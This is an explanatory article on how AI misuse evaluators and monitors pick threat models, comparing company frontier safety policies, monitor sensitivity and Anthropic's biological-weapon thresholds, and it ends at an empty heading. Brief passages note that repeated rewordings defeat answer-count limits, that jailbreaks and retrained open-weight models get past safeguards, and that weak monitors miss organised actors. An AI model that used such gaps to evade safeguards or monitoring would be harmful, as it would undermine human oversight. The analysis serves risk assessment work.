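# Choosing threat models for AI misuse: how evaluators and monitors decide whom and what to look for

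## What a threat model is and why choosing one matters

Misuse of artificial intelligence is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm, for instance when someone has a chatbot draft fraudulent letters or a coding model help break into a hospital's network. It does not include accidents. Companies that develop AI systems test for misuse before they release a model and look for it afterwards, as do some government institutes. The same model can answer chemistry questions, write software and imitate a bank manager's prose, so the list of possible harms is practically endless, and no team can examine them all.

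Testers therefore work from threat models. A threat model describes who might cause a harm, how they would do it, what resources they would have, and what the AI system would add. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, reports in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) that developers adapted the practice from cybersecurity and national security. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guideline for developers, uses the term "threat profile" for much the same thing and gives it four parts: the malicious task, the actor, how the actor would use the model, and how that use would lead to harm.

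### One fraud, several tests

In invoice fraud, someone poses as a company's supplier and asks the accounts department to pay the next bill into a new bank account. The fraudster is the threat actor, the person or group that the threat model assumes will try to cause the harm. The pathway is the series of steps from intention to harm. In this case, the fraudster has to find out which suppliers the company uses, write a believable message, answer the clerk's questions, receive the money, and move it before the bank reverses the payment. The bottleneck is the step that stops most people who try, and it is where help from an AI system matters most. Uplift is how much more the actor achieves with the AI system than with the other means available, such as a search engine or translation software.

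Suppose the actor is a lone beginner who writes the victims' language badly, and the main obstacle is writing a convincing message. Evaluators could sensibly test this by recruiting people who know the language poorly, giving half of them the model and the other half translation software, and having experienced clerks judge which messages they would have believed. Researchers call this an uplift trial.

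Changing only the actor changes what the evaluator should measure. A criminal group that employs fluent writers gains little from better prose. It is limited by how many conversations its staff can carry on at once, so the evaluator should count how many one operator can run with the model, and at what cost. A model that writes no better than translation software would look harmless in the beginners' trial but could still triple the group's output.

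If the pathway changes so that the beginner telephones instead of writing, the test has to cover imitating a voice in live conversation, and results on written messages no longer apply. If the fraudster still writes but banks start checking whether the name on the account matches the supplier's, the bottleneck becomes getting the money, and the evaluator has to find out whether the model helps anyone get past that check. The comparison can also change. If kits of ready-made fraudulent letters already circulate for free, the people without the model should get those kits, because comparing against translation software alone would overstate the uplift.

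*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) runs a similar exercise on a more serious case. An imagined decision maker worries that AI could enable software developers with no security training to attack critical infrastructure. If the decision maker narrows the concern to people who already work at the plant or utility, evaluators no longer need to test the skill of researching a target from outside, because an employee knows the place. They need to test whether the model can help someone move between machines inside the network without standard security software detecting it.

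*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) shows how much the choice of threat model can matter. It presents nine models of AI-assisted cyberattack, and current AI systems raised the estimated risk above the baseline in seven of them. An evaluator who had picked one of the other two would have reported no uplift from the same generation of AI systems. The gains did not go consistently to low-skilled or to high-skilled attackers. The researchers split risk into the number of actors, the number of attempts, the probability of success and the damage per attack, and found that all four contributed. (In the fraud example, the beginners' trial measures the probability of success, while the count of correspondences per operator measures the number of attempts.) The researchers advise against using their exact figures for decisions, so the study is better read as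 a demonstration that results vary by scenario than as a measurement of the risk.

### Testing before release and watching afterwards

An evaluation tests what a model can do or help with, usually before release. Monitoring means searching a deployed model's traffic for misuse. In the fraud case, the evaluator runs the letter-writing trial, while the monitor looks through real conversations for people who are deceiving accounts departments. The evaluator can choose which actor to study but must use stand-ins, whereas the monitor has real offenders in the traffic but finds only those whose behaviour the filters and investigators can recognise. If a model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run its parameters, the developer has no traffic to watch and must rely on what it foresaw.

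Zhang (2026) points out in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that every evaluation method rests on assumptions about the actor. Evaluators often leave these assumptions unstated. Automated question sets are easy to repeat but poorly represent the back-and-forth of a real project. The results of red-teaming, in which specialists play the attacker, depend on which specialists take part and what resources they have. The results of uplift trials depend on the participants, the tasks and the time allowed. Even the scoring rule involves an assumption about the attacker. If evaluators count a task as solved when one attempt in a hundred succeeds, they are assuming someone with more patience and money than if they allowed five attempts. Zhang wants evaluators to specify the adversary in advance, much as medical researchers register a trial's analysis plan.

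A missing threat model is easier to notice in evaluation than in monitoring. An evaluator who omits one leaves a capability untested, but an outsider can spot the gap by reading the list of tests. A monitor who omits one may report zero cases, just as if nobody were attempting that kind of misuse. If a developer builds its filters and evaluations from the same list of harms, any harm missing from the list goes both untested and unmonitored.

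Monitoring also has many unsolved methodological problems. In 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST, the US standards agency, held three workshops with practitioners. The resulting report, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), describes gaps, barriers and open questions.

### Three stages and the one before them

*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) puts evaluation and monitoring into one sequence. It divides the investigation of a particular malicious use of an AI system into plausibility, performance and observed use.

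Plausibility is the question of whether X can do Y at all, even once. Red-teamers usually answer it, and they don't need full proof. The use counts as plausible if the model can do a task close to Y, or if it falls short by a margin that later improvements could close. A negative answer is harder to trust, because the testers may have missed the right prompt or failed to give the model a tool it needed. Goldstein and Sastry call this the capability elicitation problem.

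At the performance stage, researchers ask how well, how reliably and how cheaply X does Y, and whether it beats the alternatives. Goldstein and Sastry cite a field experiment in which the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent human-written and AI-written letters to 7,132 US state legislators. The legislators' offices answered the AI-written letters only a few percent less often. This suggests that people could use AI to fake public opinion. It does not show whether anyone will, and researchers cannot ethically give the tool to a propaganda agency to find out.

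Observed use is what people actually do with X. Investigators look at what people use it for, who they are and how often they use it. Evaluators might prepare for terrorists who want to design a new chemical weapon, then discover that terrorists use the model to plan their communications and the timing of an attack. Or they might find that the people asking about chemistry work for a state with little expertise of its own. Either finding should change the threat model and the next round of tests.

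All three stages take Y as given. Goldstein and Sastry put the search for candidate Ys into a "Stage 0", risk identification, and list five ways to go about it:

- ask experts in different fields;
- study past incidents and misuses of related technologies;
- go through taxonomies of risk and drill down to specific applications;
- consider what policymakers are worried about;
- use threat-modelling methods to find weak points in high-risk systems.

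They leave a systematic review of such methods out of scope, and they acknowledge that threat ideation, or thinking up possible threats, limits the whole assessment. Their example is a system with a synthetic voice and radio access. If nobody asks whether it could break into air traffic channels and cause a crash, no red team looks for that ability and no experiment tests whether it would fool pilots.

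This is a serious limitation, because most of the five ways lead back to harms already suffered or named. The Frontier Model Forum describes a partial remedy. Analysts can start from a catastrophe and work back to the model, or start from the model's abilities and ask what someone could do with them. The Forum recommends combining the two. Developers then have to shorten the resulting list of risks. The Forum's criteria for including a risk in a company's framework for extreme dangers are added risk over existing tools, severity and scale, a credible pathway to harm, and speed or irreversibility. Invoice fraud would probably fail on severity. These criteria are a reasonable way to ration attention, but developers can apply them only to risks that someone has already proposed.

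### What a silent monitor shows

Vets have worked for decades on how to interpret surveillance that finds nothing, because countries that sell cattle want to show that their herds are free of a disease. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* (Meletis, Conrady and colleagues, 2024) describes the task as quantifying "the evidence of absence from the absence of evidence". The strength of that evidence depends on how likely the infection was beforehand and on the surveillance's sensitivity, which is the probability that it detects the infection if present.

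The same calculation works for a monitor of AI misuse. The numbers that follow are illustrative. Suppose that an analyst gives a 10% chance that a certain kind of actor is active on a platform, and that a year passes without a detection. Suppose also that investigators weed out false alarms, as the veterinary calculations usually assume. Bayes' theorem then gives

P(active | no detection) = P(active) × (1 − sensitivity) / [P(active) × (1 − sensitivity) + P(not active)]

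If the monitor would catch such an actor 80% of the time:

0.10 × 0.20 / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90) = 0.02 / 0.92 ≈ 2.2%

If it would catch one only 5% of the time:

0.10 × 0.95 / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90) = 0.095 / 0.995 ≈ 9.5%

If the actor is present on 100 of 1,000 such platforms, the good monitor raises no alert on 20 of those 100 and the poor one raises none on 95. Neither raises an alert on the other 900. After a year without alerts, an analyst using the good monitor can lower the estimated chance that the actor is present from 10% to about 2%, while one using the poor monitor can lower it only to about 9.5%.

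Waiting longer helps little. If each year's misses were independent, the poor monitor would need more than 31 years without a detection to match what the good one achieves in one year. The misses are unlikely to be independent, since a filter that cannot recognise a kind of behaviour this year will probably not recognise it next year. New actors can also arrive. *An evaluation of the sensitivity of acute flaccid paralysis surveillance*, on polio in Australia, finds that the chance of new introductions and the sensitivity of the surveillance limit how much confidence repeated silence can build. If there is a 2% chance each year that the actor turns up on a platform that was free of it, the analyst with the poor monitor starts the second year with an estimate of about 11.4% that the actor is present, higher than the original 10%, even though the monitor detected nothing in the first year.

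A second source of information helps more. *Combining information from surveys of several species*, a study of a tapeworm in Sweden, Finland and mainland Norway, multiplies together each survey's chance of missing the parasite. If the poor monitor's developer also received reports from banks that would expose the actor half the time, independently of the filter, the chance of missing the actor would fall to 0.95 × 0.50, or 47.5%, and a year with no detections or reports would lower the analyst's estimate to about 5%.

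The sensitivity in these calculations depends on both the monitor and the actor. A filter that catches 80% of beginners with crude letters might catch 5% of organised groups that spread their work over many accounts, so a lack of alerts is evidence that beginners are absent but almost no evidence that the groups are. Few outsiders can tell which figure applies. The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends that developers periodically test their detection systems, including by red-teaming, but when Goldstein and Sastry wrote in 2024, no third party verified that companies would catch particular misuses.

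### How the choice goes wrong

Evaluators and monitors are drawn to misuse that someone has already caught because data on it is available, although undetected cases may differ systematically from detected ones. They also favour harms they can score with a question set over those that take months of trial and error in a workshop, because the former are easier to measure. Recent events lead them to expect last year's method again next year, even though people who ignored an earlier AI model may take up a better one. Mirror-imaging, the assumption that an adversary reasons and chooses as the analyst would, can lead a technically gifted tester to prepare for technically gifted attackers. Employees who believe that their company wants to ship a product also have a reason to play down risks and leave novel misuses untested.

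Misjudgements of this sort are much older than language models. Goldstein and Sastry recount that, in the 1980s, US government analysts feared that publishing encryption code would let the Soviets break into American networks. The threat that emerged was criminals using encryption to hide their activities, including exchanging child sexual abuse material.

Intelligence agencies have developed procedures for exposing assumptions like these. The U.S. AI Safety Institute starts with a simpler step, asking developers to record how they selected their threat profiles, why they judged the coverage adequate, and how they will add new ones. A reviewer could see from such a record that a company had planned for lone beginners but never considered organised groups.

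## Which actors and harms company safety policies single out

A frontier safety policy is an AI developer's published rules on which severe risks it tests for and what it does if a model is found to be dangerous. Examples are OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (version 2, April 2026). Most of these policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that require the developer to strengthen its safeguards. If a model could guide a beginner through making a biological weapon, the developer might have to add filters before release or not release the model. Twelve companies had published a policy by the end of 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, the nonprofit that introduced the idea in 2023.

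The obligations in a company's safety policy cover only the harms the policy lists. They also depend on whom the company imagines doing the harm, because help that an expert wouldn't need can determine whether a student succeeds.

### The attackers that companies describe

Zhang copied every phrase describing an attacker from the twelve policies as they stood on 21 April 2026. The survey covers harm from cyberattacks and from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The table paraphrases the results, except for the xAI entry, which is based on thresholds that METR reproduces from an earlier version of that company's policy.

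| Developer and date | CBRN weapons | Cyberattack |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Feb 2025 | someone who is not a subject expert | moderately skilled, e.g. undergraduate-level knowledge of offensive cyber work |
| Anthropic, Apr 2026 | known weapons: people with a basic technical background; novel weapons: moderately resourced teams with experts | none |
| Cohere, Feb 2025 | none | none |
| G42, Feb 2025 | an individual with introductory biology | a "determined actor" |
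| Google DeepMind, Sep 2025 | low to medium resourced actors | well-resourced states |
| Magic, Jul 2024 | a non-expert, or an expert | a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1m of compute; an expert |
| Meta, Apr 2026 | small cells of low or moderate skill; well-resourced, highly skilled groups | only a comparison with expert teams |
| Microsoft, Feb 2025 | several levels, from medium skill to a PhD | several levels, from low skill to a well-resourced expert |
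| NAVER, Aug 2024 | none | none |
| Nvidia, Feb 2025 | none | none |
| OpenAI, Apr 2025 | a novice with a basic relevant technical background; an expert | "unilateral actors", "professional hackers" |
| xAI, 2025 | none | none |

Magic, which builds coding models, describes its attacker in the most detail. Its threshold is a model that would give an undergraduate with a set amount of time and money a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure. An evaluator could recruit people of roughly that ability and would know how much time and money to allow them. Google DeepMind's "low to medium resourced actors" is much less specific, since budgets of $5,000 and $500,000 might both qualify. Magic is this specific only about cyberattacks. For biological weapons, it distinguishes a non-expert from an expert but leaves out time and money.

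Microsoft grades a model's danger by the skill of the people it could help. A model is rated high if it meaningfully helps someone with a science or engineering education make a known weapon, and critical if it gives a low-skilled person the same help. The logic is sound, since more people can use a model that requires less skill. But an academic degree is a rough measure of the ability to make a weapon, because it is better evidence of theoretical knowledge than of practical experience. Zhang draws on a study of weapons programmes by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who distinguishes people with advanced theoretical knowledge from those who also have practical experience.

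The policies of Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia describe no attacker, and they are the only three of the twelve in which METR found no capability thresholds. This is probably not a coincidence, because a threshold defined by how much a model helps has to specify who is being helped. xAI avoided the need to specify this by counting answers. Its model could be released only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 of a set of restricted questions on biology and chemistry. Outsiders could check such a rule fairly easily, but it doesn't account for repeated attempts. If a model just inside the limit had a 5% chance of answering each rewording of a question, independently of the others, someone who tried twenty rewordings would have a 64% chance of getting an answer.

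Zhang's quotations largely match the policies, but some describe the attacker less than their place in the survey suggests. Meta's entry for cyberattack describes flaws that would take expert teams a month or more to find, but doesn't specify who would exploit them. OpenAI mentions "unilateral actors" when it describes the possible catastrophe, but its cyberattack thresholds don't mention any attacker. Google DeepMind's threshold, in METR's excerpt, refers to high-impact attacks and also doesn't mention an attacker. One likely reason is that OpenAI and Meta are worried about models that carry out much of an attack unaided, which would make the attacker's skill matter less, although someone would still have to choose the target and intend the damage.

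Companies can also change the victim they imagine. In the version of its policy that METR excerpted in December 2025, Meta worried about a model that could break into a fully patched corporate network with state-of-the-art protection. By April 2026, the network needed only the security typical of its kind, but the break-in also had to cause large-scale casualties or significant financial loss. The earlier version asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" an attack, while Meta now sets its high threshold at a model that could "substantially contribute" to one. A model that didn't qualify as dangerous under the old wording might qualify under the new wording even if its abilities hadn't changed.

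Most of the companies in the survey keep their best models on their own servers. Zhang notes that major developers of open-weight models, such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, have largely not made this kind of disclosure, even though they will have no traffic to monitor after release.

### How a harm gets onto the list

OpenAI gives its closest attention to what it calls Tracked Categories. It measures these abilities at each major release and prepares safeguards for the day a model crosses a threshold. To qualify, an ability must create a risk that is:

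- plausible, meaning that someone can identify a causal pathway from the ability to severe harm;
- measurable, with tests that closely track the potential for that harm;
- severe, which for OpenAI means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars;
- net new, meaning that nobody could bring about the same outcome at that scale, at that cost or with that actor using existing tools, such as those of 2021;
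- instantaneous or irremediable, so that the damage is felt at once or nobody can feasibly repair it.

Biological weapons meet OpenAI's criteria for the harms it tracks. An attacker would have to come up with the idea, acquire and grow an agent, and release it, and OpenAI has experts write test questions for each stage, including the troubleshooting of laboratory work. A dangerous pathogen could kill far more than thousands of people, and nobody can recall a contagious agent after its release. A novice with the tools of 2021 would probably have failed in the laboratory, so success with a model's help would be new.

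OpenAI puts chemical and biological weapons in the same category, but it gives priority to biological tests and treats the results as indicators for both. Its stated reason is that biological attacks could be more severe. This saves effort, but it assumes that a model's help with biological weapons is a good indication of its help with chemical ones. Someone who needs to handle corrosive precursors to make a poison faces different obstacles from someone growing bacteria.

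Nuclear weapons fail, though hardly on severity. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological abilities to a list of Research Categories, for risks that need further study before it can track them. It explained that the expertise needed to build a working bomb is classified and that fissile material and specialised equipment are hard to get. It added that outsiders cannot fully study the subject. OpenAI does not go through its criteria one by one, but measurability is the plainest failure, and the physical barriers also make it doubtful that a chatbot's advice would change the outcome. The company still trains its models to refuse high-risk requests about weapons and tests those refusals. (In the same revision it dropped persuasion from the framework altogether, as not meeting the criteria.)

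A company can leave a harm off its safety policy's list because it has no way to test for that harm. This is a reasonable way to decide where to spend a testing budget, but the list will mislead readers who take it for a ranking of dangers.

Meta's four criteria are almost the same as OpenAI's, but Meta includes measurement in its plausibility criterion by requiring a scenario that it can simulate. OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's earlier framework informed its own list, so the two companies' agreement is weaker evidence that the criteria are right than if each had chosen them independently.

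Under Meta's procedure, staff and outside experts first define a catastrophic outcome, then write threat scenarios that could lead to it, list the abilities a model would need, and choose tests. One outcome is large-scale casualties or significant financial loss through fraud, extortion and scams. In the scenario for it, software picks victims, wins their trust over long conversations and moves the money, at a much lower cost than without advanced AI. One ability that would enable this is running tens of thousands of realistic accounts at once with little human help.

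Meta's policy on catastrophic risks covers invoice fraud because Meta adds the victims together. A single false invoice is far too small to matter on Meta's scale. OpenAI uses nearly identical criteria but has no category for fraud. The difference shows how much a policy's coverage depends on whether the company counts the harm from a single attack or from everything that a new ability makes possible.

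The threshold for severity also varies. The Frontier Model Forum sets it at harm to many people or tens of billions of dollars in damage, a tenth of OpenAI's figure. It notes that the British government's risk register sets the threshold for a catastrophic event at more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds. California's law on frontier AI, which METR quotes, sets it at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A cyberattack that destroyed $50 billion of property without hurting anyone would meet the Californian and Forum thresholds for damage but fall well short of OpenAI's.

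The Forum describes finding candidate risks through forecasting studies, expert surveys, workshops, exercises that simulate a crisis, and histories of comparable technologies. Some developers also look at how people use released models. The Forum says an unlikely risk can still be credible, but concedes that developers have limited evidence about how extreme harm would occur. Its member companies have converged on CBRN weapons, advanced cyberattacks and dangerous autonomous behaviour, and each company covers at least two of the three.

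OpenAI's criteria, set out in its Preparedness Framework, date from April 2025 and may soon change. In May 2026 the company published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how its practices fit Californian and European law. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The company warned that the two documents might define catastrophic risk differently. By August 2026 it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, as its models approached or crossed thresholds it had first drawn up largely in 2023, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

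### Fixing the attacker before the test

Zhang's remedy for vague attackers is a grid of six attributes, each divided into four or five tiers.

| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication (skill with AI) | types requests into existing products | makes breakthroughs in the field |
| Prior domain knowledge | knows nothing of the subject | has intuitive mastery of it |
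| Organisational capacity | one person or a handful | an institution of 100 or more |
| Operational infrastructure | what the public can get | large, purpose-built facilities |
| Financial capacity | under $1,000 | $10 million or more |
| Time horizon | under a day | six months or more |

The grid helps evaluators find what a threat model leaves unspecified. Magic states its undergraduate attacker's education, time and money, but not their AI skill, associates or equipment, which an evaluator also has to settle. An attacker who can only type requests into a chat window will run into the developer's filters, whereas one who can retrain an open-weight model may remove its safeguards.

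Changing the tier then changes the test. Under Magic's profile, the participants should be strong computer science students working for three months with up to $1 million of compute. If the tier allowed only a week and under $1,000, the same students would have far less time and compute. Zhang quotes a price of $3 per million tokens (fragments of words) for output from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model. At that price, $1 million buys about 333 billion tokens and $1,000 buys about 333 million. Zhang also cites work by the UK AI Security Institute in which larger token budgets went with higher success rates on cyber tasks, so a model might seem safe in the smaller test but dangerous in the larger one.

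If the attacker instead has the same time and money but already breaks into networks for a living, the participants should be professional security testers. They could perhaps do much of the job without a model, so the evaluator would measure how much time and money the model saves them. Magic uses a similar measure in its threshold for experts, a tenfold fall in the cost of finding unknown flaws or breaking critical infrastructure.

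To register the attacker in advance, Zhang would have each company fill in all six attributes in its safety policy and explain, with every new model, how its tests matched them. An outside body would check both documents and keep a public register of time-stamped profiles, with dangerous details removed. This would stop a company whose model gave alarming help to trained biologists from saying afterwards that it had only ever been worried about beginners.

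It would also show where companies disagree. Zhang compares the present situation to ratings of companies' environmental and social records. Six agencies' scores correlated at between 0.38 and 0.71, partly because the agencies chose different things to rate. Two AI developers that both report "no significant uplift for low-skilled actors" may likewise have tested quite different people.

The proposal is a master's capstone written at Tsinghua University in June 2026. Zhang built the grid from existing literature and personally judged its quality against a published checklist. The paper reports no trial in which evaluators used the grid or two people independently graded the same attacker to see whether they agreed.

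There is reason to doubt that they would, because Zhang's own worked examples don't follow the definitions. One example is a radicalised graduate researcher with minimal experience of AI beyond consumer products. That description fits the lowest tier of technical sophistication, but Zhang assigns the next tier up, which is for people who run their own models. The other is a criminal gang with "intermediate" AI skills, which Zhang places in the "advanced" tier. The gang also rents its infrastructure, yet the profile puts it among actors who own and control theirs. Each error would change the test. For example, an evaluator who used the tier assigned to the researcher would give participants a model that they control themselves, when the person described would be using a commercial chatbot.

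The tier boundaries look more certain than the data justify. For the time horizon, Zhang combines the planning periods of terrorist plots with the number of days that hackers spend inside a network before someone notices. The second figure depends partly on how quickly defenders detect the hackers, and it excludes preparation before the break-in. Zhang admits that the two sources cover different phases and treats them as rough proxies. Only 272 of the 1,360 terrorism cases had usable dates, and the summary of those cases is inconsistent. Zhang reports that the middle half took 20 to about 95 days, but the quartiles listed in the paper give a range of 20 to 285 days.

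False precision is therefore a danger, and it would be worse if an auditor approved a profile because all six boxes were filled in. The grid allows 12,500 combinations (five attributes with five tiers and one with four), with no guidance on which should be tested. It also records attackers' capabilities but not their goals, so a gang seeking ransom money and a group trying to cut off a city's water could have identical codes. Magic's attacker, with exactly $1 million, falls on the boundary between two financial tiers, where nothing important changes.

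The main idea is still useful despite these objections. Evaluators already have to choose participants, a time limit and a budget, so they can publish these in ordinary units and state which actors the choices are meant to represent. If they are unsure, they can give a range, which Zhang's scheme permits. "Computer science students, three months, up to $1 million" is clearer than a string of tier codes, and critics can dispute it.

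### What a severity filter leaves out

Around January 2026, people used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to make sexualised images of real people who had not consented. This case meets some of OpenAI's criteria more clearly than others. The pathway to harm is plausible, since it has already happened. Testers can easily measure it by submitting photographs of consenting volunteers and counting how often the model complies. Whether the harm is net new is debatable. People could fake such pictures before, but a chatbot cuts the skill and effort to almost nothing, and under OpenAI's wording a change in cost or in the type of actor can make a harm net new. The harm is also hard to undo, because nobody can reliably recall an image once others have copied it.

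The case almost certainly fails the remaining criterion, severity. OpenAI measures severity by deaths, grave injuries and economic damage. Humiliation and fear count only if "grave injury" includes psychological harm, which OpenAI does not specify. A lower threshold would not necessarily help. California's law sets its threshold at 50 people, but they must suffer death or serious injury in a single incident, and the law covers only particular kinds of model behaviour, such as expert-level help with a CBRN weapon. Pictures that many users request separately fit that definition poorly.

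The attackers in company policies also have little in common with the people who made these images. A Grok user with a photograph and a minute of free time would rank lowest on all six attributes in Zhang's grid. Companies thinking about catastrophes mostly start with someone who has a basic technical education, because mass killing takes some skill. By choosing harms by severity, they have also excluded ordinary users who need no skill to cause harm.

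METR's comparison, published the month before, summarised xAI's policy as covering malicious use, including CBRN and cyber weapons, and loss of control over AI systems. Of the twelve companies, METR's summary listed child sexual exploitation as a threat only for Cohere. The others may still address such abuse outside these policies. OpenAI writes that its wider safety work addresses many harms below its policy's threshold, and Meta handles gradual or partly reparable harms through other processes.

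The Frontier Model Forum argues that frontier safety policies should stay narrow. A catastrophe may come without adequate warning and leave no chance to try again, so a developer has to prepare before there is any evidence of misuse. With more common harms, it can learn from early cases and adjust. These policies can also require drastic responses, including halting a model's development, and a company that had to consider such responses for every kind of abuse would soon weaken them. The Forum adds that governments broadly agree on how serious weapons of mass destruction are, while views of other harms vary between cultures. Cohere's and Nvidia's policies offer some support for this position, since both cover a wider range of harms and neither sets capability thresholds or describes an attacker.

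The argument that companies can learn from early cases is weaker than it sounds, because the people in those cases have already been harmed. xAI could change what images Grok would generate, but it could not retrieve the ones users had already saved and shared. A company can call a harm remediable because it can fix its product, even though the victim has no remedy.

The effort of testing is also a poor reason to leave out non-consensual images. Testing whether a model helps a novice make a pathogen can take laboratories, experts and months, whereas testing an image generator takes a set of photographs and an afternoon. Meta's treatment of fraud shows that a company can take small harms seriously by adding them up. Meta could do this because fraud losses are measured in money. The harm from non-consensual images has no agreed unit, but a company could at least count the people affected.

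Another objection is that company promises are hardest to check for the harms with the most recorded victims. OpenAI and Meta publish the thresholds that trigger action on catastrophic risks, but the same documents contain no comparable triggers for the harms they leave to other processes. An outsider therefore cannot tell from the documents how much abuse a company would tolerate before withdrawing a feature.

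Developers could give both sides of this dispute most of what they want by keeping the power to halt a model for catastrophic risks and attaching lesser consequences, such as delaying or removing a single feature, to published limits on common harms. xAI's ceiling on answers to restricted biology and chemistry questions was already a suitable kind of rule. For images of real people, the ceiling would have to be far below 1 in 20, because that rate would still allow up to 50,000 pictures per million requests.

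## Biological weapons: testing whether AI helps novices

Developers who test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon usually have a beginner in mind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" and gives an undergraduate degree in science or engineering as an example. OpenAI, Amazon and G42 describe similar people in their policies.

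Evaluators test whether AI helps novices mainly because there are so many of them. Anthropic argued that a model able to help beginners could "greatly increase the number of actors" capable of causing damage with biological weapons, and it saw no clear reason to expect defences to improve enough to compensate. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in a million would try to make such a weapon. Ten million people with technical degrees would then include about ten who would try, whereas 500 leading specialists would almost certainly include none. If AI raised each beginner's chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, the expected number of successful attacks would rise from 0.001 to 0.1.

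This reasoning assumes that beginners fail because they lack expertise. If they mostly fail because they can't get materials or because they give up, better advice will change little. It also assumes that the wish to build a weapon is spread evenly, although a state can pay specialists to work on one. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) addresses the objection about materials by pointing to cheaper supplies and more standardised equipment, which would leave know-how as a larger part of what stops beginners. The company still describes the danger as unlikely, though very severe.

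The choice of attacker also affects which safeguards seem necessary. In May 2025, Anthropic stopped requiring its security standard for the beginner threshold to protect against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains in its change log that the threat comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. A universal jailbreak, a trick that reliably gets past a model's safeguards, is more likely to lead to that than an employee who steals the model. A company worried about one well-funded state might reach the opposite conclusion.

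### How Anthropic revised its attacker

Anthropic publishes dated versions of its policy, so outsiders can follow how it has changed the attacker it imagines.

| Date of wording | Supposed attacker | The model's contribution | Weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| By March 2025 | people with basic technical backgrounds | significant help | any CBRN weapon |
| Added March 2025 | moderately resourced state programmes with expert teams | substantial uplift to their development work | any CBRN weapon |
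| February 2026, known weapons (CB-1) | people with basic technical backgrounds | significant help | chemical or biological, with serious potential for catastrophe |
| February 2026, novel weapons (CB-2) | for example, moderately resourced teams backed by experts | significant help | chemical or biological, far more damaging than COVID-19 |
| May 2026, novel weapons (CB-2) | a well-resourced team without a world-leading specialist | doing the specialist's part | chemical or biological, at least comparable to COVID-19 |

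The state-programme threshold introduced an attacker who already has experts, so Anthropic had to define uplift differently. Its examples included designing new weapons and greatly speeding up existing work. Two months later, it released Claude Opus 4 with the stronger safeguards attached to the beginner threshold. Anthropic had not established that the model had crossed that threshold, but it could no longer confidently rule out that Opus 4 would help beginners. Its policy required it to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was safely below it.

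Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) set separate thresholds for known and novel weapons. The threshold for known weapons still concerned beginners. The one for novel weapons referred to "threat actors (for example, moderately resourced expert-backed teams)" instead of the earlier "moderately resourced state programs", so the attacker no longer had to be a state. Neither threshold still covered radiological or nuclear weapons.

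The old state-programme threshold covered a model that greatly sped up an expert team's work on a known weapon. In the new version, one threshold refers to known weapons and people with basic training, and the other refers to novel weapons. Read literally, neither covers a model that is useless to beginners but saves trained biologists a year of work on a known weapon. Anthropic might still act if it found that a model could do this, but these definitions wouldn't require it to.

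Changing the definition can also change how worrying the same model looks. James Zhang, who proposed the grid of attacker attributes, reports that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes. He quotes a milder statement, that a clear rule-out "may soon be difficult or impossible". In its *Risk Report* (2026) from the same month, Anthropic applied the new categories and judged that Opus 4.6 could not yet give well-resourced actors uplift in making novel weapons. The two judgements are compatible because the model could speed up a state programme's work on known weapons without helping it make novel ones.

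In May 2026, Anthropic rewrote its novel-weapons threshold "to better track the threat model of concern", the only reason given in its update log. The new threshold describes AI that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing novel weapons. The footnotes describe a team that might have millions of dollars and the support of people with recent PhDs from leading programmes, but lacks a top specialist, of whom there are perhaps a few hundred in the world. To meet the threshold, the model would have to make recruiting one unnecessary.

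Anthropic also specified the baseline, which is what the team could do with only the best AI models of 2023. If each new model were instead compared with the one before, it could look harmless because it was only slightly better, even as the improvements added up.

It is hard to say whether the revision made the threshold easier or harder to cross. A model must now be able to replace a world-leading specialist, which is more demanding than giving significant help, but the harm no longer has to go far beyond that of COVID-19. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a third-party record of changes to company documents, Anthropic described the revision as a clarification. That seems to understate it, since the attacker, the amount of help and the scale of harm all changed.

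This distinction mattered in June 2026, when Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* reported that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but the company judged that the model had not crossed CB-2. Significant help might have been enough to cross the threshold under February's wording, if the resulting weapon were novel and destructive enough, but May's wording allowed Anthropic to accept that the model gave such help and still conclude that it did not replace the missing specialist.

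The status of CB-1 is less definite. When Anthropic (2026) announced the February rewrite, it explained that its models had clearly approached some thresholds but that it was often unsure whether they had passed them. It applied the safeguards anyway, and the July 2026 version of the policy commits it to keeping protections at least as strong. Those protections include continual searches for jailbreaks and classifiers that block dangerous answers. For biology, Anthropic described a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing them was only weak evidence that the risk was high.

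### Two trials with different answers

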